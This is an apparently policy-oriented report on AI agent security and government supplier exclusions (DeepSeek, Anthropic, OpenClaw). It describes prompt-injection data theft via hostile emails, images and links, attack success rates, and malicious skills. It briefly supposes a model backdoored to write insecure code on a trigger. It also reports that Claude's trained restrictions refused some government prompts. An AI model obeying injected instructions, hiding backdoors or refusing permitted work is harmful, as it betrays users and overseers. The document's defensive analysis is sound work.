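Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker uses the untrusted content to give the agent instructions and the outside connection to collect the data. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails. An agent that searches a ministry's archive but reads nothing from outside never receives the attacker's instructions. If an agent reads the public web but has no access to private data, an attacker may fool it but has no private data to steal.

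An agent that handles email can read private messages, receive text from strangers, and send messages itself. Asking it to "answer my meeting requests" therefore creates this dangerous combination without any unusual tools. A chatbot cannot read the mailbox or send from it.

An agent that cannot send email may still leak data by loading an image from a website or producing a link. China's CNCERT warned that messaging apps that preview links can leak data even if no one clicks them, according to ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026).

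Products from established suppliers have had the same weakness. Willison lists cases in Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Slack, among others, and notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. People who combine tools from different makers, as OpenClaw encourages, have no vendor to make such fixes.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it does not cover every kind of damage. An agent that can't send anything out can still follow a hidden instruction to delete a folder.

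### Mistakes, routine transfers and local models

An agent can do harm even when nobody is attacking it, for example by deleting the wrong messages or sending a reply its user never wanted. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a February 2026 Business Insider report that OpenClaw deleted email belonging to Meta's director of AI alignment. The director presumably knows more than most officials about how AI systems go wrong. Backups can help recover deleted mail, but they do little once a message has reached the wrong person.

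An agent can also send data outside the office when it is working as designed. Some products send whole files in addition to the text that a remote model needs to process. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) describes a module in KimiClaw, Moonshot's version of OpenClaw, that reads local files and uploads them to the company. In further guidance in August, the PCPD (2026) warned that some agents may use personal data to train models, which is not the purpose it was originally collected for. This raises the same questions for governments about suppliers and jurisdiction as TikTok did.

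Running the model on the office's own computer prevents most of this routine transfer, though a skill or search tool may still contact outside servers. The other two dangers remain, because a local model processes the same hostile emails and can misinterpret the same commands. It may even be more vulnerable to prompt injection if its developer has done less to train it against such attacks than the large companies do with their newest models.

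### Flaws, exposed installations and malicious skills

Niu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that security researchers had already disclosed more than 130 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw that year. One of them let an attacker run commands on someone's computer after a single click. The project fixed that flaw in version 2026.1.29. *ASTELD* (2026) reports later repairs too, but describes them as mostly reactive, closing known routes without changing the design that created them. The count is high partly because a popular open-source program attracts many people looking for flaws.

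Users added to the problem by setting the program up insecurely. According to Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks*, the security company Censys found over 21,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, many of them leaking unencrypted keys and login tokens. An IT department that installs updates quickly and keeps the program off the public internet would avoid much of this, but an employee who installs it alone at home may not.

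Estimates of how many skills are malicious differ widely:

- Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, scanned 3,984 skills for the security company Snyk and confirmed by hand that 76, or 1.9 percent, were malicious. They had no time to check everything their scanner flagged, so the true number was probably higher. Another finding was that 13.4 percent of the skills had at least one critical security problem.
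- Freshfields gives a figure of about 12 percent for ClawHub.
- *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a much larger survey, of 98,380 skills from public registries, which confirmed 157 as malicious from their behavior. That is fewer than two in a thousand.

These studies covered different catalogs and used different tests. The share in ClawHub also depended heavily on a few accounts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. An account only had to be a week old to publish a skill. The skills stole browser passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data.

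*MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 87 percent of which delivered conventional malware. A government can reduce this danger with rules it already has for other software, such as letting staff install only what the IT department has reviewed. But some skills fetch instructions from a website each time they run, and the site's owner can change those instructions after the review. Snyk's researchers found such unverifiable dependencies in 2.9 percent of the skills on ClawHub.

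### How often attacks succeed

Niu and colleagues tested 406 attacks on OpenClaw and two hardened variants, NemoClaw and SeClaw. They ran each attack in a copy of a real installation, planted fake passwords, and monitored nine places where they might leak. They also checked whether a planted instruction survived a restart and whether a hostile document changed what the agent did. Success rates ranged from 20 to 70 percent across five models and the three programs. With standard OpenClaw, hidden instructions in files and emails worked 17 percent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 67 percent against Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

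An agent's risk depends on the program as well as the model. Wang and colleagues ran 205 test cases, covering 13 kinds of hostile activity, on OpenClaw and five Chinese adaptations. With the same model, Kimi K2.5, attempts to spread to other machines succeeded in 8 percent of tests on OpenClaw and 67 percent on KimiClaw. The categories averaged only about 16 cases, so the percentages are imprecise, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. A ministry that has approved a model still needs to examine the agent built around it.

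Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced, and newer ones resist prompt injection much better. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for attacks on Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through the screen, attackers succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1 percent. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Anthropic's Opus 5 later withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

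OpenAI's results are similar. Cross (2026) reported in October, in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, that the company put the model's resistance to instructions hidden in outside content at 97.13 percent.

Whether this is good enough depends on how often someone attacks. If each hostile email had an independent 2.87 percent chance of success, an attacker would need to send 24 for a better than even chance that at least one would succeed. Real attempts are not independent, and most attackers are less skilled than professional testers. But a foreign intelligence service can hire skilled people, and it can try every employee in a ministry. Willison considers even 95 percent protection a failing grade in security.

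The tests may also make the models look safer than they are. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the common tests had become too easy for the company's latest models, which is why it trained an AI system to find new attacks. Anthropic's Claude Code has an automatic approval mode that had no failures in a commissioned test of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. According to Heaton's *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (2026), the researcher Johann Rehberger then broke it in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of attempts. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built around office work, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, but Rehberger's result is consistent with them. A score of zero means that the attacks in that test failed, but an attack designed for a particular agent may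 still succeed.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The company's incident report traces the theft to June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. Binance replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer about a fake job and got him to download a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets.

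AI's role in the theft is disputed. The day after it happened, before Binance had explained anything, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed Eric Schiffer's prediction that many AI attacks would follow. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the hack to employees' use of AI to write software, which its headline calls "vibe coding". The June engineer had wanted an AI coding tool, but a malicious advertisement led him to a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software, which infected his computer. He could have made the same mistake while looking for almost any developer tool.

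In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says that apart from the hijacked tool, every step was a classic technique and "none of it required a model". He says the new element was that the victim had AI. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) likewise notes that Binance's preliminary account does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft.

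The published facts best fit Segal's reading that the AI tool gave people who had already broken in a way to reach more machines. The published accounts don't explain what permissions the tool had or whether prompt injection played any part, so the case is weak evidence about prompt injection, but it is fairly good evidence that an employer's own AI tools can help an intruder. A ban on OpenClaw or on a foreign supplier would not have covered a tool that Binance ran itself.

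### How much the safeguards help

The strongest argument against banning agents is that an employer can make them considerably safer. Niu and colleagues compared standard OpenClaw with SeClaw, which adds a sandbox, checks on skills and several other defenses. Averaged over the five models, 53.5 percent of attacks succeeded against standard OpenClaw and 34.9 percent against SeClaw. The rate for NemoClaw, which only separates the program's core from the part that runs its tools, was 51.7 percent.

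Much of SeClaw's advantage comes from having fewer features. Malicious plugins bundled with skills succeeded every time on the other two programs and never on SeClaw, because SeClaw doesn't load any plugins bundled with skills. Its users therefore lose the useful ones too. Restricting what skills may do lowered the success rate of the relevant attacks by 28 percentage points. The reduction was 12 points for checks on outgoing data, 9 for checks on whether an action was authorized, 6 for a filter for hidden instructions, and about 1 for protection of the agent's memory.

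The benefit also depended on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, SeClaw cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 70 to 22 percent. With Opus 4.6, it changed almost nothing overall, and the success rate of attacks on the agent's memory and settings rose from 10 to 32 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro became more vulnerable to hidden instructions. An IT department therefore has to test the combination it plans to use, and should repeat the test when either part changes.

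The effect of human confirmation is harder to judge because these figures don't isolate it. The PCPD recommends confirmation for steps such as sending data or changing system settings, and it would have saved the budget file if the official had read the screen. But people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, and vendors are starting to ask for confirmation less often. Willison noted that Anthropic has made Claude Code's automatic approval mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

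For the official with the meeting requests, a fairly safe agent would read the mailbox and calendar, have no access to the shared drive, load no outside images or links, and save its replies as drafts. The official would still have to read and send them, but would no longer have to copy text into a chatbot or search for a free hour. An employer can impose these settings on software it manages, but it can't count on each employee to choose them in OpenClaw. The South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun barred the program instead, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks*.

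## Orders that exclude a supplier: DeepSeek and Anthropic

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, China, released its R1 model in January 2025, and its chatbot quickly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US app store. Within weeks, governments including those of Taiwan and Canada were telling staff to keep it off their work devices. In 2026 the US government went further and used a supply-chain law to exclude DeepSeek from parts of its systems, along with Anthropic, an American company that had been supplying the Pentagon.

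### The first bans on DeepSeek

Governments imposed the first restrictions on DeepSeek in days, because most used powers they already had over their own equipment. Congress took almost three years to pass its TikTok ban.

| Date in 2025 | Body | Instrument | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's IT agency | Network block | DeepSeek's chatbot on Pentagon networks |
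| January | US Navy | Instruction to personnel | Work devices |
| 31 January | Taiwan's digital ministry | Administrative instruction | Government agencies, public schools, state-owned enterprises, critical infrastructure |
| 31 January | Governor of Texas | Governor's order | State-issued devices |
| 4 February | Australia's Department of Home Affairs | Mandatory direction under the government's security rules | Apps and web services on government systems and devices; existing copies to be removed |
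| Early February | South Korean ministries, including defense, foreign affairs and industry | Each ministry's own decision | Access from work computers |
| February | Canada's chief information officer | Notice to departments | Government mobile devices |
| 10 February | Governor of New York | Statewide directive | State-managed devices and networks |
| 11 February | Governor of Virginia | Executive Order 46 | State devices and networks |
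| March | US Commerce Department | Notices to staff | Government devices |

Stan mentions a similar step in Tennessee. These measures mostly let officials use DeepSeek at home on their own phones. But Virginia's order bars anyone from using DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), so it applies even to a visitor who connects a private phone in a state building.

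According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, the governor justified the ban on the grounds that the Chinese government might obtain users' data and that researchers had found security flaws, such as data sent without encryption. DeepSeek could fix the flaws with an update, but it would still be subject to Chinese law. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas focused on the supplier's nationality and introduced bills that would have kept other Chinese models off state devices too.

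Italy's action against DeepSeek often appears in lists of bans on official use, but it was an order to the supplier to protect the public, and it did not depend on whether officials used the app. On 30 January 2025, the Italian data protection authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority had asked what data they collected and where they stored it, and the companies had replied that European law did not apply to them. In South Korea, while ministries were blocking DeepSeek at work, the privacy regulator got the company to suspend new downloads of the app for everyone from mid-February until late April. The company could end that suspension by changing its privacy practices, but those changes would not necessarily satisfy a defense ministry.

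### The 2018 law and the order against Acronis

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gave the US government a standing procedure for excluding suppliers, so it would not need a new statute for each company. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the law to the 2017 directive against Kaspersky. The law provides two ways to exclude a supplier, and the government used one against DeepSeek and the other against Anthropic.

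The first route begins with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body. Anyone inside or outside the government can refer a supplier or product to it, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains. The council reviews the evidence, some of which may not be public, and can recommend that agencies stop buying from the supplier, remove its products, or both, but it cannot order them to. The secretary of homeland security decides whether to issue an exclusion and removal order for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for the military, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. A supplier may therefore be barred from one part of the government while another still buys from it.

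The second route, section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, lets an agency head exclude a supplier from the agency's purchasing without a recommendation from the council. The agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but the agency head can postpone both if the matter is urgent.

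The government issued its first order through the council in 2025, seven years after Congress created the council. The order excludes Acronis AG, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the order on 18 September, although it had been in effect since 11 July. It has no end date and covers contracts involving the intelligence agencies and systems that hold sensitive compartmented information, an especially restricted kind of intelligence.

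The Acronis order contained no public justification, according to Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains*. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the government was worried about a foreign state, a flaw in the software or something else. Contractors whose contracts included the relevant clause still had to begin a "reasonable inquiry" immediately into whether they had supplied Acronis products. This meant searching the information they already held, but an audit wasn't required. The DeepSeek order is much more informative.

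### The Homeland Security order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 on 24 July 2026, after reviewing the council's recommendation and evidence. The public learned of it on 19 October, when the department posted a notice on the Federal Register's website. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, accordingly treated the notice as the disclosure of an old order. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) sets out what agencies have to do:

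1. They must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates at once. This includes taking the products off agencies' approved lists, service providers' equipment lists and online marketplaces.
2. They must remove products from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".
3. An agency that wants to keep a product has 60 days to request an exception. It needs a compelling justification, such as harm to a critical mission, and has to describe any other safeguards it would use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, approves or refuses each request in writing.
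4. Until the removal is complete, Homeland Security encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic, log activity, limit what data can leave and flag anything unusual.

"Immediately" is a demanding deadline compared with the 90 days that agencies had in 2017 before they had to start removing Kaspersky. The notice does not specify how to count the 60 days for requesting an exception. If they ran from the date on the order, they ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the notice appeared. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but a software company that sells to them may have learned of it only after its customer could no longer request an exception.

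Those duties fall on agencies, and the order affects contractors mainly through their contracts. DeepSeek can't take part in federal contracts, and a company whose product uses a DeepSeek model must replace the model or lose its civilian agency customers, unless one of them obtains an exception. The order does not cover agencies' national security systems or systems for compartmented intelligence. Congress had already passed a law in December 2025 against using DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The order also does not affect private computers or personal use, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

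Homeland Security's main reason for excluding DeepSeek is that it collects user data and is subject to Chinese law, a combination that had also counted against TikTok. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the security services broad access to private companies' infrastructure. Opening an account gives the company personal information and may let it recognize a user's device later. An official's prompts could reveal more, since asking a chatbot to improve a negotiating brief means pasting in the brief. The department argued that such material could become "actionable intelligence".

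Its other reasons concern the software. Security researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and the department wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

China's foreign ministry said the United States was stretching the concept of national security and politicizing trade. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Washington has been accusing Chinese AI companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and in September 2026 three US security agencies said that DeepSeek and five other companies had extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from American models this way. Punishing DeepSeek for that would be trade policy more than protection of government files. But the order does not cite the accusation, and Stan reports that the White House held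 off in June on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist. An administration that mainly wanted to hurt DeepSeek would probably have started with the blacklist, which would hurt the company more than losing some federal offices that were mostly avoiding it anyway.

### When anyone can download the model

The order is hardest to apply to third-party products. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines, alter it and sell the result. Kaspersky knew which companies built its code into their products because they had to license it first. DeepSeek has no list of the companies that use its models, because a product can include one without any payment, contract or account.

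Suppose an American company sells an agency a tool for summarizing documents. It could have used DeepSeek in at least four ways:

- The tool sends each document to DeepSeek's servers in China. All of Homeland Security's concerns apply.
- The company runs an unaltered copy of a DeepSeek model in an American data center. The documents never reach DeepSeek, but the product is still built on its model.
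- The company has trained a copy further on legal documents and given it a new name. The product is plainly derived from DeepSeek's model, though neither the name nor the behavior may reveal this.
- The company has trained a model from another developer on answers that DeepSeek's model produced. The tool contains none of DeepSeek's weights.

The order's wording covers the first two cases and most likely the third. Whether it covers the fourth depends on how broadly one reads "developed using". The broadest reading would include an ordinary calendar program whose programmer had once asked DeepSeek to fix a bug. No agency could enforce that, and it is hard to believe that Homeland Security intended it. Agencies need a narrower definition before they can work out how to find hidden DeepSeek components.

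The second case is also the best argument against such a broad order, because a model that an agency runs on its own computers doesn't have to send anything to its maker. The Chinese government can compel DeepSeek to hand over the data on its servers, but that data wouldn't include documents DeepSeek never received. If data leakage were the only danger, a ban on DeepSeek's apps and online services would be enough, and agencies could keep using a capable free model.

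The reply has to rest on the possibility that something is wrong with the model itself. Conventional malware in the downloaded files is easier to deal with, because an IT department can scan the files and run the model on an isolated machine. A developer could also train a model to behave badly in rare circumstances, such as writing insecure code when a prompt mentions a certain ministry. Nobody can reliably detect such training by inspecting the weights, and testers might never try the right prompt. Homeland Security's published reasons include no evidence that DeepSeek has done this. As with Kaspersky, the department relies on what the company could do or be made to do.

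How much this matters depends on the access the model gets. A DeepSeek chatbot on an offline computer, with an official reading its answers, could give bad advice but would have great difficulty sending secrets to anyone. The same model inside an agent could email them out, even with no connection to DeepSeek. A total ban is therefore easier to defend for agents than for offline chatbots. The order does not distinguish between the two, although an agency could have asked for an exception and offered to keep the computer offline as a safeguard.

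### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier until early 2026. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the federal trial court for the Northern District of California in one of the company's two lawsuits, describes the history. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. The Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to work on top secret projects. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

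Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In such warfare, an AI system could identify a target, decide that it met the conditions for an attack and launch the weapon.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term permitting "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do, and that surveillance law was written before AI could do what it now can with data about Americans. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pete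 Hegseth, secretary of what the administration now calls the Department of War, had meanwhile ordered on 9 January 2026 that all the department's AI contracts include the "any lawful use" term.

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps force it to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to meet defense needs. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

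At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump announced on social media that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted a directive that told the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. He made formal determinations on 3 March. On 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

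### What each court judged

Anthropic faced four measures, and two courts ruled on different ones. News reports often treat them as a single ban that one court struck down and another restored.

| Measure | Legal basis | Reach | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's directive, 27 February | None cited in the post | All federal agencies | Northern District of California, 27 August | Unlawful |
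| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | Supply-chain designation, announced online | Defense contractors, including their unrelated business | Northern District of California, 27 August | Unlawful |
| Supply-chain designation, 3 March | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement law | Pentagon purchases for national security systems | Northern District of California, 27 August | Unlawful |
| Exclusion, 3 March | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the 2018 act | Pentagon systems and contractors' work on them | D.C. Circuit, 25 September | Upheld, 2–1 |

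Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the 2018 act allows only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under section 4713.

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it the notice that the Fifth Amendment requires. She also found that the designation under section 3252 exceeded the statute and was arbitrary. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures before her. The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after installation, which the government later backed away from. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that Lin rejected the company's separation-of-powers claim and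 ruled for some agencies that had not acted on the ban or had taken only interim steps. She also accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI vendor it liked.

The appeals court had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the argument in May, two of the three judges also dwelt on the unpredictability of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling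 the model "a fundamental black box".

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. He found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also recently disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. Katsas held that the Pentagon had given the company prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at oral argument, dissented.

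The wording of the two statutes may account for part of the difference. Section 3252 defines supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 refers to "any person", and includes someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. A company that openly negotiates its contract terms is hard to call an adversary, but much easier to call a person that designs its product to refuse certain tasks. Critics think the majority read section 4713's definition too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe other threats. CCIA, a technology lobby group, fears in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might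 count as a supply chain risk.

On constitutional questions the wording doesn't explain the disagreement. Lin found retaliation and inadequate notice in the same dispute in which Katsas found neither.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In late November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the petition by early December 2026, so the section 4713 exclusion stood. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude off its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but defense contractors may use it in unrelated business. The president's directive gives civilian agencies no lawful reason to avoid it.

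### The charge of retaliation

The record contains a good deal of evidence that the government excluded Anthropic to punish a critic rather than to avoid a danger. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company's petition cites Hegseth's announcement, which attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology".

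The government's conduct was also hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the software he then called a risk. After the designation, the department kept negotiating and told the company that the two sides were "very close". By August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in sensitive areas. Lin concluded that nobody who really thought the company might sabotage its software would act this way.

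The majority in Washington had the simpler explanation that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing one contract term. In January, Hegseth had already demanded that term in every AI contract, which suggests a general policy and not a response to anything Amodei had written. A customer that ends a contract over an unacceptable term isn't normally punishing the seller's opinions, even if it also insults them.

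This explanation fits a decision to remove Claude from military systems fairly well but the wider measures poorly. A disagreement over autonomous weapons gives the Department of Agriculture no reason to stop using Claude, and a contractor's use of Claude for its own payroll has no effect on a military operation. The retaliation charge is strongest against the two directives of 27 February, which the appeals court did not rule on. The section 4713 exclusion is a closer case, because the Pentagon could have ended its contracts without declaring the company a security risk, and the statute permits exclusion only where no milder measure is reasonably available.

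Hegseth cited urgency to exclude Anthropic before hearing its response, although the two sides had been negotiating for months and Anthropic had offered to help with a transition. Anthropic says in its petition that it first saw the government's factual basis on 19 March, more than two weeks after the determination. It also complains that it received less procedural protection than organizations the government accuses of foreign terrorism.

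### Two kinds of dependence

Both exclusions can be defended on grounds of sovereignty, meaning here a state's control over the tools it uses to govern. Governments fear that another state can compel DeepSeek, and that Anthropic can decide how a government may use its product.

The case against foreign control is strongest where a government can't check what the supplier does. An agency can't inspect DeepSeek's servers, and the company might be legally unable to reveal a request from Chinese intelligence. But the argument depends on the supplier receiving data or being able to change the product later, so it is very strong for DeepSeek's online service and considerably weaker for a copy of the model that an agency has downloaded and runs itself.

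Thayer (2026), whose institute supports the administration, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But Thayer objects to a company becoming essential to a mission while reserving control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure the tool will work when they need it. There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove a president who uses surveillance badly but have no say over Anthropic's usage policy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the appeals court majority's view that balancing the competing risks is up to the president and the secretary of war.

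Anthropic's control was still limited, however. Lin treated it as undisputed that the company had no technical means of enforcing the two contractual prohibitions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov's monitoring software recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them, and the software could not block anything. Anthropic did control training, and the Pentagon eventually argued that its real concern was changes the company might make before deploying each new version.

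That is a legitimate concern, because training can make a model refuse a task that no contract forbids. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A customer can also test a new version before installing it, and keep the old one if the new one refuses too much. But the concern applies to every AI company, since each trains its own models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". This is a reason to test all suppliers' models, or to insist on a right to keep old versions. It is little reason to single out the company that stated its limits in the contract, since a less candid supplier could train the same limits into its model without disclosing them.

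A government that wants a model its supplier can never withdraw or alter should prefer one whose weights it can download and keep, such as DeepSeek's. Claude would better suit a government worried about Chinese influence because its supplier, Anthropic, is American, but Anthropic decides how it may be used. An American model with downloadable weights would address both concerns if it were good enough for the work.

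Governments outside the United States have both problems with American suppliers. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the restrictions a few weeks later after agreeing on safeguards with the company. A foreign ministry that depended on either model would have been subject to Washington's decisions even if it had excellent relations with Anthropic. Relying on Microsoft's Copilot instead, as Sweden's ministries do, would not have helped, because Microsoft is subject to the same government.

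## The OpenClaw notices in China and Hong Kong

The Chinese notices about OpenClaw are unpublished, unlike the American notice on DeepSeek and the court rulings on Anthropic. Outsiders know of them mainly through Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026), a report dated 11 March. Hong Kong's government publicly followed within a week.

### What Bloomberg's sources described

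Bloomberg's sources described several instructions, some stricter than others, according to the report reprinted by ThePrint as *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026). The sources asked for anonymity because the announcement was private.

| Instruction | Recipients | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not install OpenClaw on office devices | Government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks | People familiar with the matter; Reuters had two sources of its own |
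| Tell a superior about copies already installed, for a security check and possible removal | Several of these bodies | Some of Bloomberg's sources |
| Do not install it on office computers or on personal phones that use the employer's network | Certain employees, including some at state-run banks and government agencies | Some of Bloomberg's sources |
| The same ban, extended to relatives | Families of military personnel | One source |
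| Get approval before using it | Other bodies | Bloomberg's sources |

The general warning is the best-supported claim. Reuters could not verify Bloomberg's report at first, but the same day it found two people who confirmed that agencies and state firms had warned their staff. The claim about military families is the least supported because it comes from only one person. Such a ban could make sense, since an officer's relatives may keep sensitive messages and photographs on their own devices, but nobody has explained who would enforce it or how.

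The notices vary, which suggests that each body wrote its own, perhaps from a common instruction. Bloomberg sent written questions to the industry ministry and to the commission that supervises state-owned enterprises, but neither replied immediately.

Without the texts of the notices, outsiders can't check who gave the original order, which law or internal rule it relied on, or what happens to an employee who ignores it. They also can't tell whether a phone that only joins the guest Wi-Fi "uses the network", or whether the notices have an end date. Most importantly, they can't tell whether "OpenClaw" meant only the original program or also the versions from Tencent, Alibaba and others. Bloomberg wrote that staff had to report "related apps", which hints at a broad meaning, but that phrase may be the reporters' own.

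### The warnings the authorities published

The public warnings came out in the same few days. CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, issued the first technical one on the evening of 10 March. It described OpenClaw's default security settings as "extremely fragile" (China Daily, 2026) and pointed out that the major Chinese cloud platforms were all offering one-click installation. Easy installation makes insecure defaults more dangerous, because people who install a program with one click seldom check its settings afterwards.

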